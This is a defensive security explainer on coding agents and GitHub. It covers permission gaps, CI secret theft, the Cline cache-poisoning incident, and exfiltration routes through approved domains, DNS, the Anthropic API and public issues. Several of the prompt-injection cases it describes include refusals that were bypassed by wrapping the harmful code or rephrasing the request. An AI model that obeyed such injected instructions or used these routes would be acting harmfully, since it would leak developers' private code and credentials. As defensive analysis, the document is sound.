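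| Edit workflow files | Contents and Workflows | Run new commands on a build runner | Block pushes that change those files, or require their owner's approval |
| Move a tag | Contents | Make a version number point to different code | Restrict who can update tags |
| Publish a release | Contents | Offer users a harmful download | Restrict who can create version tags |
| Comment | Issues or Pull requests | Reveal private text or trigger other automation | No ruleset covers this, so withhold the permission |
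| Approve a pull request | Pull requests | Supply the approval that a harmful change needs | Require approval from a code owner or a particular team |
| Merge a pull request | Contents | Put a harmful change in the main branch | Require approvals and passing tests |

A code owner is a person or team responsible for particular files. The rule against creating version tags doesn't stop an attacker from replacing a file attached to an existing release.

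Some repositories can't use all of these rules. Only private and internal repositories on GitHub's paid Team plan can use the rule that blocks changes to chosen files, so a public project has to rely on review to protect its workflow files. A private repository on a free plan can't use rulesets at all.

Withholding the Workflows permission can also limit merging. Aviator, whose app merges pull requests automatically, warns that without this permission the app may get an error when it tries to merge a change to a workflow file.

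### Gaps in the rules

The rule that requires a pull request doesn't require anyone to approve the request. An agent that can push, open pull requests and merge could open one for its own change and merge it immediately. To prevent this, the administrator also has to require at least one approval.

An approval can also go out of date. Suppose a colleague approves the login fix on Monday, and a hijacked agent pushes another commit to `fix-login` on Tuesday. Monday's approval still counts unless the administrator has set GitHub to dismiss approvals when the code changes. A less strict setting keeps old approvals but requires at least one from someone other than the last person to push.

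An attacker with write access can also dismiss a review that asked for changes if the reviewer isn't available, unless the administrator has limited who may dismiss reviews.

An attacker could also falsify test results, because any person or program with write access can set the result of a status check, the pass or fail mark that a test reports to GitHub. A hijacked agent whose token allows it to set these marks could record a failed login test as passed. The administrator can prevent this by requiring the result to come from a specific app.

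An attacker might try to avoid the test instead, because GitHub skips some workflows if the commit message contains a skip instruction. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that a skipped check stays pending, which blocks the merge if the rules require that check. If they don't, the untested change can be merged.

Administrators can also exempt people, teams and apps from a ruleset. If an exempt developer gives an agent their token, the agent is exempt too. Anyone who can read a repository can view its rulesets, so an attacker can look for gaps in a public project's rules before writing the issue.

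### From a test script to production secrets

In a cloud session, the agent may have no password for the company's servers, but the workflows that test and deploy its code often do. A hijacked agent could reach those passwords in four steps:

1. The agent adds a few lines to the script that runs the login tests, then pushes the `fix-login` branch.
2. The push starts an existing workflow that tests every branch.
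3. The workflow gives the test job a password for a company server, then runs the script from the agent's branch.
4. The added lines read the password and send it to the attacker.

The agent needs only the Contents permission for this, since it hasn't changed the workflow file. Blocking changes to `.github/workflows` therefore wouldn't help.

Withholding secrets from outsiders' forks doesn't help either, because the agent pushes to a branch in the repository itself, as a trusted colleague would.

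Someone without write access can sometimes get a similar result through `pull_request_target`, the event that gives a workflow the repository's secrets. If the workflow then downloads and runs code from that person's fork, the code can use the secrets. GitHub (2026) calls this a "pwn request" and blames it for several attacks on the software supply chain. Since June 2026, the `actions/checkout` step has refused by default to download a fork's code in the situations attackers commonly exploit. GitHub also added this protection to older versions, though maintainers can opt out. These changes don't affect a branch that an agent pushes to the repository itself.

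A maintainer could limit the workflow to pushes to the main branch, so that pushing `fix-login` wouldn't start it. An agent with the Workflows permission could get around this by removing the restriction on its own branch, because GitHub reads the workflow file from the pushed commit.

Deployment passwords are better protected in a GitHub environment, which is a named destination, such as "production", with its own secrets and rules. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that an environment can make a job wait for a person's approval and restrict access to secrets. The person who approves the job still has to read the code it will run, including the test scripts.

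### Which pushes start a workflow

The token used for a push determines whether GitHub starts a workflow. When a workflow pushes code with its own GITHUB_TOKEN, GitHub normally doesn't start another workflow. Without this rule, a workflow that adds a commit after every push could restart itself forever.

A hijacked pipeline agent can push a changed test script, but the push won't start the workflow that would run it, because of a rule that GitHub describes as a way to prevent workflow loops.

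There are exceptions. If GITHUB_TOKEN opens or updates a pull request, GitHub queues the tests but doesn't run them until someone with write access approves. The token can also start workflows through `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, two events that people and programs use to trigger workflows deliberately. If a deployment workflow accepts one of these events and the token has the necessary permission, a hijacked agent could start that workflow directly.

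For maintainers who don't want test runs to wait for approval, GitHub suggests using a GitHub App's installation token or a personal access token instead, because pushes with either one start workflows automatically. But this change also lets a hijacked agent's code run without approval.

Cloud sessions that push with a developer's token don't have this protection. GitHub treats the push to `fix-login` like any other push by that developer, and the tests start immediately.

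### Comments that trigger deployments

Some teams deploy software by commenting on a pull request. The tool Atlantis, for example, changes a company's servers and networks when someone posts a particular command, so anyone whose comments it accepts can change those systems without pushing code.

In its warning about Auto-fix replies, Anthropic names Atlantis, Terraform Cloud and workflows that respond to comments. Claude posts the replies under the developer's username, so a deployment tool that checks only the username would treat a reply as the developer's own comment.

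An attacker might write a review comment asking Claude to repeat the deployment command in its reply. The attacker has no permission to deploy, but the developer does, so the deployment tool might accept Claude's comment. Anthropic advises developers to check a repository's automation before turning on Auto-fix, and to consider leaving Auto-fix off where a comment can deploy infrastructure.

Pipeline agents carry part of this risk too. A comment posted with GITHUB_TOKEN normally won't start another GitHub workflow, but it can still trigger a tool on a separate server that watches for comments.

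### Who can approve the agent's work

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. Suppose a team requires one approval, and a developer asks an agent to rewrite the login form. If the agent opens the pull request under its own bot account, the bot is the author, so the developer may be able to approve it. The change could then reach the main branch without anyone else reading it.

Requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push doesn't solve this, because the bot pushed last. The team could require two approvals so that at least one comes from somebody else.

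If the agent opens the pull request as the developer, the developer can't approve it. But the agent may then be able to approve other people's pull requests in the developer's name. A contributor with limited access could open a harmful pull request and steer a colleague's agent into approving it. If the rules require only one approval, the change would be ready to merge.

### Copilot's limits

GitHub addresses several of these problems in Copilot cloud agent. It doesn't let people approve pull requests that they asked Copilot for or that came from an automation they set up. GitHub documents this rule for Copilot, so a team using another company's agent needs to check whether the person who requests a pull request can also approve it.

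| Limit on Copilot | Can an administrator turn it off? |
|---|---|
| It can push to only one branch | GitHub documents no setting for this |
| It can't approve or merge pull requests | GitHub documents no setting for this |
| The requester can't approve its pull request | GitHub documents no setting for this |
| Workflows wait for a person's approval | Yes |
| Security tools check its code | Yes, one tool at a time |

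The single branch Copilot can push to may already exist. If someone mentions `@copilot` on a pull request, Copilot can push to that pull request's branch, even if a colleague has already approved the pull request. The setting that dismisses old approvals after new commits therefore still matters.

If workflows are held for approval, a changed test script can't use them to reach production secrets until someone approves the run. In March 2026, GitHub added an option to skip this approval because the wait slows down testing (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

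People who keep the approval step can still miss the attack. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in `.github/workflows`, but a changed test script can also steal a secret and may look much less suspicious.

By default, Copilot also checks its code for security flaws, vulnerable dependencies and exposed secrets, and runs Copilot code review on it. Administrators can disable individual checks, for example when one takes too long (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026). These tools may catch an exposed password or a known type of flaw, but they are less likely to detect a harmful change that looks like ordinary project code.

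GitHub signs Copilot's commits and links each one to its session's log. This helps investigators identify which session made a change, but a commit from a hijacked session also gets a valid signature.

### The Cline incident

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Shortly before, a researcher had shown how a GitHub issue opened by a stranger could lead to the theft of Cline's publishing tokens. Cline's agent was a pipeline agent whose GitHub token couldn't push code.

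*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account, reports that the team added a workflow on December 21, 2025 that used Claude to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow's GitHub token could only read the repository and write to issues. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the workflow gave Claude excessive permissions, which was true of Claude's tools but not of the token.

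The researcher, Adnan Khan, publishes as adnanthekhan. In *Clinejection*, he explains how an attacker could get from an issue to a release by way of the GitHub Actions cache, where workflows keep copies of downloaded packages to save time:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title persuades Claude to install a package. The installation runs the attacker's program on the build runner.
2. The program fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, so GitHub deletes the older entries.
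3. The program saves altered packages under the names that Cline's nightly release workflow looks for.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow loads the altered packages, and they steal its publishing tokens.

The second step had become easier a month before Cline added the workflow. GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite a cache entry, so the attacker has to make GitHub delete it first. In November 2025, GitHub went from removing excess entries once a day to removing them immediately, which let an attacker replace them within minutes.

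Cline's ordinary releases didn't use the cache, but this offered little protection because the tokens for nightly releases could publish ordinary ones too. The two extension marketplaces tie tokens to a publisher and npm ties them to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both nightly and ordinary releases.

Khan tested the first step in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key, and Claude ran the program every time. He based the rest of the path on Cline's public workflow files and on Cacheract, a tool he had written to demonstrate cache attacks and had already used in other repositories. He didn't steal Cline's tokens in the test.

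He reported the problem on January 1, but Cline didn't act until he published it on February 9. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. Somebody deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one kept working. The team checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

The next day, someone anonymously emailed Khan, claiming to have working Cline tokens for npm and OpenVSX, one of the two marketplaces. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

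On February 17, an attacker used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0. The only change, apart from the version number, was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the incident low severity, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

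How the attacker got the token is less certain:

| Question | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Did someone publish version 2.3.0 with a stolen npm token? | Yes, according to Cline and the advisory |
| Had someone tampered with Cline's cache? | Probably. Khan found failed nightly runs between January 31 and February 3 that matched a known sign of Cacheract |
| Did that person get in through an issue? | Unproven. Khan calls it the most obvious path |
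| Did the same person steal the token and publish the release? | Unknown |

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had described, but Khan only presumes this. Rizwan explains how the flaw could have exposed the token, but doesn't identify the issue that started the attack or trace the theft step by step.

Cline has since stopped using AI to sort issues and removed the cache from workflows that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with a method that lets npm verify which GitHub workflow is publishing. An attacker can no longer steal a permanent token, but malicious code inside the publishing workflow might still be able to publish.

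### What GitHub and npm changed

In June 2026, GitHub blocked the cache attack that Khan had described. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that a workflow can no longer write to the main branch's cache if outsiders can trigger it and it runs in the main branch's context. A workflow like Cline's, which started whenever anyone opened an issue, meets both conditions, so it can now read the cache but not write to it.

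Workflows that run on a push or a schedule can still write to that cache, so if a harmful change gets into the main branch, its build could leave altered packages there for a release workflow. According to GitHub, a newer setting, `cache-mode`, lets maintainers restrict cache access for each workflow or job.

npm has made stolen publishing tokens less useful as well. With staged publishing, which maintainers have to turn on, a new version waits until somebody approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub, which runs npm, also announced that npm version 12 would stop packages from running installation scripts by default. That would have stopped Cline 2.3.0 from installing OpenClaw automatically. It would also have made Khan's first step harder, although an attacker could have asked Claude to run a different command.

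### What remains after a session ends

An attacker's instructions may remain after a cloud session ends and its VM is removed. If a session expires and the developer reopens it, Anthropic starts a new VM and restores the conversation. If that conversation includes a stranger's GitHub issue containing the instructions, the model may read them again.

The developer can also continue the conversation on their own computer with `claude --teleport`, which can download the session's branch. This takes the attacker's text and any harmful code out of the isolated VM. If the agent then follows the attacker's instructions or runs the code, it may be able to reach files and passwords on the developer's computer.

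Harmful instructions last longer if somebody merges them. Claude Code automatically loads files such as CLAUDE.md, as well as subagents from a repository's `.claude/agents` folder. A subagent is a helper with its own instructions that Claude can use for part of a task. An attacker could add a "security reviewer" subagent that ignores changes to the login code, and it would be available to everyone who starts an ordinary cloud session on the branch that contains it.

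Undoing the merge removes the file from the latest version of that branch, but other branches may still contain it. Undoing the merge also doesn't clear the GitHub Actions cache, so if the harmful code altered a cached package, later workflows could keep loading it after the source code looks clean. When GitHub needs space, it deletes the least recently used cache entries first, so a package that a workflow loads every night may survive longer than an unused one.

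Published software is even harder to clean up, because copies are already on other people's machines. After Cline released its corrected version, users who had installed 2.3.0 still had OpenClaw on their computers. Rizwan told users to update Cline and then uninstall OpenClaw separately if they didn't want it.

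## Where can code and secrets go when the network is restricted?

An attacker who has steered an agent into opening a private file still has to get its contents out. The simplest way is to have the agent send them to a website the attacker runs. A network allowlist, which limits the sites the agent's machine may contact, blocks this. But many of the sites the agent needs for its work let anyone with an account upload files or post text.

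### Why an approved site can still leak data

When a program on the agent's machine tries to reach a site, a proxy or firewall checks whether the site's name is on the list of allowed sites. Programs encrypt their web traffic, so a simple filter can tell which site a request is going to, but not which account it uses or what it contains.

Suppose the login form's tests download sample files from Amazon's cloud storage, so the developer allows that site. Amazon's customers keep their files in separate areas called buckets, and an attacker can rent one too. If a hijacked agent copies the private planning notes to the attacker's bucket, the filter lets the upload through because the developer has allowed Amazon's storage site.

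Cursor's agents upload screenshots to a bucket Cursor owns, and a team with an allowlist has to add that bucket's exact address. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns that if the team adds a wildcard for the whole region instead, a hijacked agent can send data to any bucket there. Anthropic's default allowlist for cloud sessions includes a broader wildcard, `*.amazonaws.com`, which isn't limited to one region.

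OpenAI's Codex has an optional preset called "Common dependencies", which includes `azure.com`, the domain of Microsoft's cloud. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) rates this preset as high risk, partly because attackers know many users will choose it and can prepare for it. PromptArmor sells security services and so has an interest in finding risks, but it cites a data theft through `azure.com` that the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated against Codex, and it reported in May 2026 that the attack still worked.

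### The model provider's own interface

An agent needs a connection to its model, so the model provider's API usually stays open. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a security researcher's post from October 2025, describes how an attacker could use this connection. The researcher tested the code execution tool in Anthropic's Claude chat app. The tool's default allowlist was short but included `api.anthropic.com`.

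A researcher hid instructions in a document and asked Claude to summarise it. Claude saved the user's private data to a file and uploaded it to Anthropic using the attacker's API key, which was in the document, so the file arrived in the attacker's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then kept refusing until the researcher surrounded the harmful code with harmless code.

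Anthropic first closed the report as out of scope, then said five days later that it should have accepted the report. In January 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described how PromptArmor had used the same method against another Anthropic product.

Neither test used a Claude Code cloud session, so they don't show whether Anthropic would stop such an upload there. But Anthropic warns that even when a developer turns network access off, Claude Code can still reach the Anthropic API, "which may allow data to exit the VM."

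### GitHub

A coding agent also needs GitHub to return its work, so an attacker can receive data through comments and commits, as Guan did. Anyone can read what the agent posts in a public repository. The agent may also be able to post in public repositories unrelated to its task. Haulos found this with a system he had built, which he describes in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*.

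Haulos's system, Airut, lets developers give Claude Code tasks by email or Slack, so its runs resemble cloud sessions more than pipeline agents. Airut's proxy limited GitHub's REST API to particular repositories but allowed all GraphQL requests. Haulos had Claude attack the system every night, and one night Claude used GraphQL to open an issue in a repository that the REST rules blocked.

The token covered only two repositories, and this wasn't one of them. The request worked because the repository was public, and GitHub lets any logged-in user or app open an issue in a public repository. Limiting a token to one private repository therefore doesn't stop an agent from publishing that repository's code in an issue elsewhere. Haulos adds that an agent with a personal access token could create a new public repository and put the code there.

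Anthropic's GitHub proxy would have blocked Claude's request to open that issue. But the default allowlist for cloud sessions also includes two other code-hosting sites, GitLab and Bitbucket, which the proxy doesn't restrict. If an attacker supplied a token for their own GitLab account, the agent might be able to push the code there.

### Package registries and other downloads

Agents need package registries to install dependencies, but people also publish packages to them. An attacker could give the agent a publishing token and have it upload private code as a new package.

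Even a download can reveal information. *CVE-2026-54316* (INCIBE, 2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could open any page on Hugging Face without asking the user. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an attacker could put files there and learn something by seeing which ones the agent fetched.

An attacker could publish one file that means "yes" and another that means "no". If the agent downloads the "yes" file, that file's download counter goes up, and the attacker learns the answer to one question about a private file. Stealing a whole codebase this way would be slow, but an access key is short enough to send in pieces. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* attributes the flaw, which affected versions before 2.1.163, to approving the domain without restricting the paths on it.

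### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a site, it looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). If the name belongs to an attacker's domain, the lookup normally reaches a server the attacker controls. An agent could put a few characters of a secret in the name, and the attacker would receive them even if the firewall then blocked the connection.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a 2025 flaw in the version of Claude Code that runs on a developer's own machine. Claude Code allowed several network lookup commands to run without asking the developer, and the researcher used them to leak values from a settings file. Claude refused to contact well-known security-testing domains but did contact the researcher's own.

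In July 2026, Anthropic said that its proxy recorded the hostnames that cloud sessions requested. Its documentation no longer mentions this record. Such a record could help investigators find a leak after it happened, but it wouldn't prevent one.

### Connectors and build logs

A connector links the agent to an outside service, such as a team's chat or issue tracker. In a Claude Code cloud session, connector traffic travels through Anthropic's servers and bypasses the environment's allowlist. So an agent that can't open an issue tracker's website may still be able to post a private file there through a connector. Anthropic advises developers to turn off connectors they don't need.

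The agent can also send data through the project's automated tests. If it pushes a test script containing private text, a GitHub Actions runner may run the script on a machine with a different network policy. Haulos describes these runners as having unrestricted network access, so the script could send the text anywhere. He extended Airut's sandbox to cover the runners.

Even if the runner's network is restricted, the script could still print the text in the build log. If outsiders can read the log, the attacker doesn't need any other connection. Claw Times's account of Guan's research on pipeline agents lists the Actions log as a place where an agent could leave stolen credentials.

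### Four vendors' network rules

The table compares the default settings of four products for developer-started work. The last column lists what a developer can check afterwards.

| Product | Default access while the agent works | What the restrictions don't cover | Who can change the setting | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Package registries and other sites on Anthropic's allowlist | GitHub, connectors, services with network secrets, and the Anthropic API | The environment's creator, or an organisation Owner if the environment is shared | The session transcript |
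| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub and the sites on its recommended allowlist | MCP servers and setup steps | Repository administrators, unless the organisation sets the rule | A warning in the pull request for each blocked request |
| Codex cloud | No internet access | Setup scripts, which have full internet access | The user who configures the environment | The task's work log |
| Cursor cloud agents | Any site | Even the strictest mode allows Cursor's services and code-hosting sites | Users, unless an Enterprise administrator locks the setting | The conversation, including tool calls |

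Codex has the strictest default, with internet access off while the agent works. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an attack that this default would block. An issue asks Codex to run a command that supposedly reproduces a bug, but the command also sends information from the latest commit to an outside server.

Copilot's firewall covers only commands that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps. A malicious dependency could therefore send out code while being installed in a setup step, before the agent has done anything. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack may bypass the firewall.

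When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request showing the address and the command. This helps a reviewer notice an attack, but no warning appears if the data leaves through an approved site, because the firewall doesn't block the request. If the command contains a secret and the repository is public, the warning might expose the secret unless GitHub removes it first.

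Even in Cursor's strictest network mode, a hijacked agent can reach code-hosting sites, which can publish whatever it sends them. Cursor's *Security overview* therefore overstates the protection when it says that restricting outbound traffic leaves a hijacked agent with "nowhere to send data."

The products also differ in how much control an organisation has. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), organisation administrators have been able to set Copilot's firewall rules for all repositories since April 2026, although by default the rules are still set separately for each repository. Administrators can also stop repositories from adding their own sites. In Cursor, a user's setting normally overrides the team's default, and a saved environment can have its own setting. Only teams on the Enterprise plan can lock the network policy.

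Anthropic doesn't let administrators add one allowlist to every member's environments. An Owner can create a shared environment with a strict list, but it appears in the menu next to members' personal environments, so a developer could choose a personal one with wider access.

### Restricting methods and paths

A program normally uses the web request method GET to fetch something and POST to submit something. OpenAI lets developers limit Codex to GET and two similar methods, HEAD and OPTIONS. This limit would stop the upload in *Claude Pirate*, which needed POST.

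Blocking POST requests wouldn't stop the leak through Hugging Face, because the agent only downloaded files. An agent can also put data in the address of a GET request to a server the attacker controls. The restriction can interfere with ordinary work, since Git normally uses POST to clone repositories over the web.

A path rule allows access to only part of a site. For example, a Copilot administrator can allow only one project's folder on a package server. This would stop an agent from using somebody else's folder on the same server, and a similar rule would have prevented the Hugging Face leak. However, the administrator has to find every path the project needs, and an install will fail if one is missing.

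Path rules don't work for GraphQL, so Haulos fixed Airut by making its proxy read the repository identifiers inside each request. He also added a way to block particular operations, such as creating issues. Anthropic blocks GraphQL completely, but Haulos didn't want to do that because it would break routine `gh` commands. He notes that the code he added makes the proxy harder to maintain and may contain security flaws.

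### Tying requests to an approved account

*Claude Pirate* recommends letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's Anthropic account. A proxy could enforce this by rejecting requests that carry a different API key. Airut similarly removes credentials it doesn't recognise.

A check on the account stops an agent from uploading files to the attacker's account on an approved service, but not from posting something in public with the developer's own account. The issue that Claude opened through Airut used Airut's own token, so the check would have allowed it. Sending data through download counts also gets around the check, because downloading a public file may not require an account.

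The check also blocks some legitimate work, such as publishing a package through a partner company's account. Somebody has to add an exception for each extra account.

Haulos points to another approach in GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in build pipelines. Infrastructure outside the agent's sandbox performs operations such as creating a pull request, so the agent doesn't need a GitHub token with write access. But somebody still has to check what the agent asks to publish.

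### Allowing the network only during setup

In each Codex cloud task, a setup script first installs packages with full internet access, and then the agent works offline by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that secrets configured for the environment are available during setup and that Codex removes them before the agent starts.

If a stranger's GitHub issue manipulates the agent, the agent can't upload files directly to a website or use the secrets. But a malicious package that runs during setup has both internet access and the secrets, so it can steal the secrets and the code without manipulating the model.

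An agent working offline also can't install a package it turns out to need, read current documentation online or test the code against a live service. A developer can allow access to selected sites, but an attacker may be able to use those too.

Claude Code's cloud sessions use one network setting for both setup and the agent's work. If a developer turns access off before setup, package installation fails. The developer could turn it off once setup finishes, because Anthropic applies the change to running sessions within about a minute. But changing the allowed sites makes Anthropic run the setup script again for later sessions, so the developer would have to turn access back on before starting another session. GitHub, connectors and the Anthropic API would stay open even with access off.

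### Scanning what the agent sends

A scanner can search the agent's output for secrets and remove them or block the output. In April 2026, Cursor's *Security & Network* described a system that rejected commits containing a secret the user had marked for protection. Cursor now says it replaces these secrets with `[REDACTED]` in commits, commit messages, command results and transcripts.

This can prevent accidental leaks in test output, but Cursor still gives the secret to the agent's machine as an environment variable. Cursor doesn't list web requests among the places where it removes secrets, so a program might be able to send the secret to an outside server without displaying it.

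Scanners can also miss a secret the agent has encoded, as GitHub's scanner did in Guan's attack on Copilot. A stricter scanner could block any text that looks encoded, but it would also block legitimate files, such as images stored as text and sample keys for tests.

Source code and private notes are harder to detect than access tokens because they have no fixed format. A coding agent is supposed to send out code, so a scanner can't block all of it. A scanner that looks for passwords would also miss private notes written in ordinary language.

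## What does a read-only clone protect, and what does it leave open?

A team can give an agent read-only access to keep it from changing anything on GitHub. If the agent is hijacked, it can't push to the main branch, move a release tag or merge a pull request, but it can still read private files and run code. People use "read-only" for at least four different arrangements, and some of them don't stop the agent from pushing.

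### Four arrangements called read-only

Suppose a developer wants an agent to review the login form without changing it. The table compares four ways to set this up.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only token | Pushing code to GitHub with that token | Reading everything the token covers, and writing with any other credential |
| Clone with no credential left behind | Pushing, or fetching more private code, with a saved login | Reading all the code and history in the clone, and using a credential stored elsewhere |
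| File system mounted read-only | Changing or deleting the protected files on that machine | Reading those files, sending them elsewhere and making changes through GitHub's API |
| Uploaded copy | Changing the original files on the developer's computer | Reading everything in the upload and, with push access, changing the repository on GitHub |

A token can be read-only for code and still allow other changes. In one example from GitHub, a workflow's token has read-only access to the repository's contents but write access to issues and pull requests. An agent with that token couldn't push a branch, but it could post a private file in a comment.

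A proxy can also block writes that the token would allow, as OpenShell's default policy does. This works only if no other rule in the policy permits them. In NVIDIA's example, a separate rule for package managers lets Python programs contact `github.com` and `api.github.com` without listing any limits on what they can do there. A team using a similar policy should test whether a Python script can push before treating the sandbox as read-only.

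A coding agent can't do much on a machine where every file is read-only, because even a test run usually writes temporary files. NVIDIA's example therefore protects system folders such as `/usr` and `/etc` but lets the agent write to its working folder. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which mounts the runner's whole file system read-only and then covers selected folders with empty ones. The empty folders hide files that the agent could still read under a read-only mount alone.

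### Secrets in old commits

A clone normally contains the project's history as well as its current files. If a developer committed a database password in February and deleted it in March, the February commit still contains it. The agent, or any other program that can read the clone, can find the password with ordinary Git commands. A credential proxy doesn't prevent this, because the password is already on the machine.

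Private repositories often contain secrets because their owners expect only colleagues to read them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain hardcoded secrets, which are passwords or keys written into the code. Briefly's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* gives the underlying figures as 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones. If the developer's 40 private repositories were typical, about 13 would contain at least one secret.

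GitGuardian, which announced the findings in a press release (GitGuardian, 2026), sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits when companies worry about leaks. It presumably needs permission to scan internal repositories, so its sample may not represent companies in general.

The 32.2% figure also doesn't show how many of the secrets still work. Of the valid secrets GitGuardian detected in public repositories in 2022, 64% were still active four years later. GitGuardian suggests that teams avoid replacing secrets because this might interrupt a running service.

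A developer can reduce the risk with a shallow clone, which downloads only the most recent commits. But if the agent can still fetch from GitHub, it can download the rest of the history. A shallow clone also makes some tasks harder, such as finding the change that broke a login form. Replacing the password is more reliable because the old one stops working, no matter how many clones contain it.

### What Claude Code uploads

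When a repository doesn't have the Claude GitHub App, `claude --cloud` uploads the developer's local copy. Anthropic says connecting GitHub with `/web-setup` doesn't change this. The command also uploads the local copy when the repository has no remote copy.

A clone from GitHub can contain only what people have pushed there. The upload's branch history may also include an abandoned experiment that the developer never showed anyone. The rest of the upload depends partly on the developer's operating system:

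| Material | macOS, Linux and WSL | Native Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Committed history of all branches | Uploaded | Uploaded |
| Uncommitted changes to ordinary tracked files | Uploaded | Uploaded |
| Uncommitted changes to tracked files with names like `.env` or `id_rsa` | Left out | Uploaded |
| Files that Git doesn't track | Left out | Left out |

On macOS, Linux and WSL (which runs Linux programs on Windows), Claude Code prints the names of the sensitive files whose changes it left out. Leaving them out protects only the uncommitted changes. If somebody has committed a `.env` file, which often holds passwords, the session starts with the committed version.

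The upload has to be under 100 MB. If the full history is too large, Claude Code tries the current branch alone, then a single snapshot of the files without their history. A small repository may therefore expose more old secrets than a large one.

A session that works from an uploaded copy of a repository can still push changes back if the developer's GitHub connection has push access to that repository. If the repository is on GitLab or Bitbucket, the session can't push to it.

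The developer can push the branch that the task needs, install the app on the repository and let the session clone from GitHub. This keeps other local branches and unfinished changes on the laptop, but it gives the app access to the repository.

### Running code from a clone

Read-only access to GitHub doesn't stop a repository's code from running on the agent's machine. Cloning is supposed to be safe because Git copies the files without running them. But Git can also download submodules (other repositories that a project includes by reference), and this feature had a serious flaw in 2025.

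The Git flaw CVE-2025-48384 affected macOS and Linux. If a submodule's path ended in a carriage return, an invisible character, Git dropped the character when it read the path back from its settings. An attacker could use the mismatch to place a script in the Git hooks folder, and Git would run it automatically when a developer or agent cloned the repository with its submodules. Git's maintainers released a fix in July 2025, but a company that builds its own machine images has to install the update in each one.

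An attacker doesn't need a flaw in Git if the agent is going to install the project's dependencies and run its tests anyway. eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration from June 2026 by 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla. The researchers asked Claude Code to set up a Python project that contained no obvious malicious code:

1. Claude Code installed the project's dependencies.
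2. It met what looked like a routine error and ran the suggested fix.
3. The fix started a setup script that looked up a text record in DNS.
4. The script decoded the record and ran it as a command, which gave the researchers remote control of the machine.

The harmful command wasn't in the repository, so code reviewers and security scanners had little to find. An attacker could also leave the record harmless while people inspected the project, then change the record without making a new commit.

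In this demonstration, Claude Code ran on a developer's own computer, where the attacker could reach browser sessions, SSH keys and GitHub tokens. In a cloud session, the same script could reach the cloned code, the environment variables and anything the proxy allows. The session's network rules might block the attacker's connection, but the demonstration didn't test them.

The developer could avoid most of this by removing the agent's ability to run commands, so that it can read the code but not install or run anything. Telling the agent not to run commands would not be enough, since a hijacked agent could ignore the instruction. Reading the code may be enough to review the login form, but an agent that has to fix the form also needs to run the tests.

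### Reading one repository and writing in another

An agent that can read a private repository can leak its contents if it can write somewhere else. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025, using an AI assistant connected to GitHub's MCP server.

The researchers opened an issue in a developer's public repository. In it, they praised the project, complained that its author wasn't well known, and asked for a chapter about the author based on the README files (introductory pages) in all of the author's repositories. The attack began when the developer asked the assistant to go through the open issues. According to BeyondMachines, the assistant could then read private repositories and put what it found in a pull request on the public one.

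The assistant needed write access only to the public repository, so making its access to the private ones read-only wouldn't have helped.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes two controls GitHub has since added to Agentic Workflows. A maintainer can list the repositories an agent may read and set a minimum level of trust for their content. In public repositories, the agent gets only "approved" content by default. But the repository list defaults to "all," according to GitHub, so a maintainer who doesn't change it relies on the token to keep the agent out of other private repositories.

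In July 2026, Noma Labs, the research team of another security company, showed that a pipeline agent could still leak private files in a similar way. Their attack, GitLost, targeted GitHub Agentic Workflow. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue and posted a comment in reply. Its agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

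The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a follow-up from a vice president of sales and included a request for the contents of a private README file. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Copilot refused the request until the researchers put the word "Additionally" in front of it. Copilot then treated the request as part of the existing task and posted the file in a public comment.

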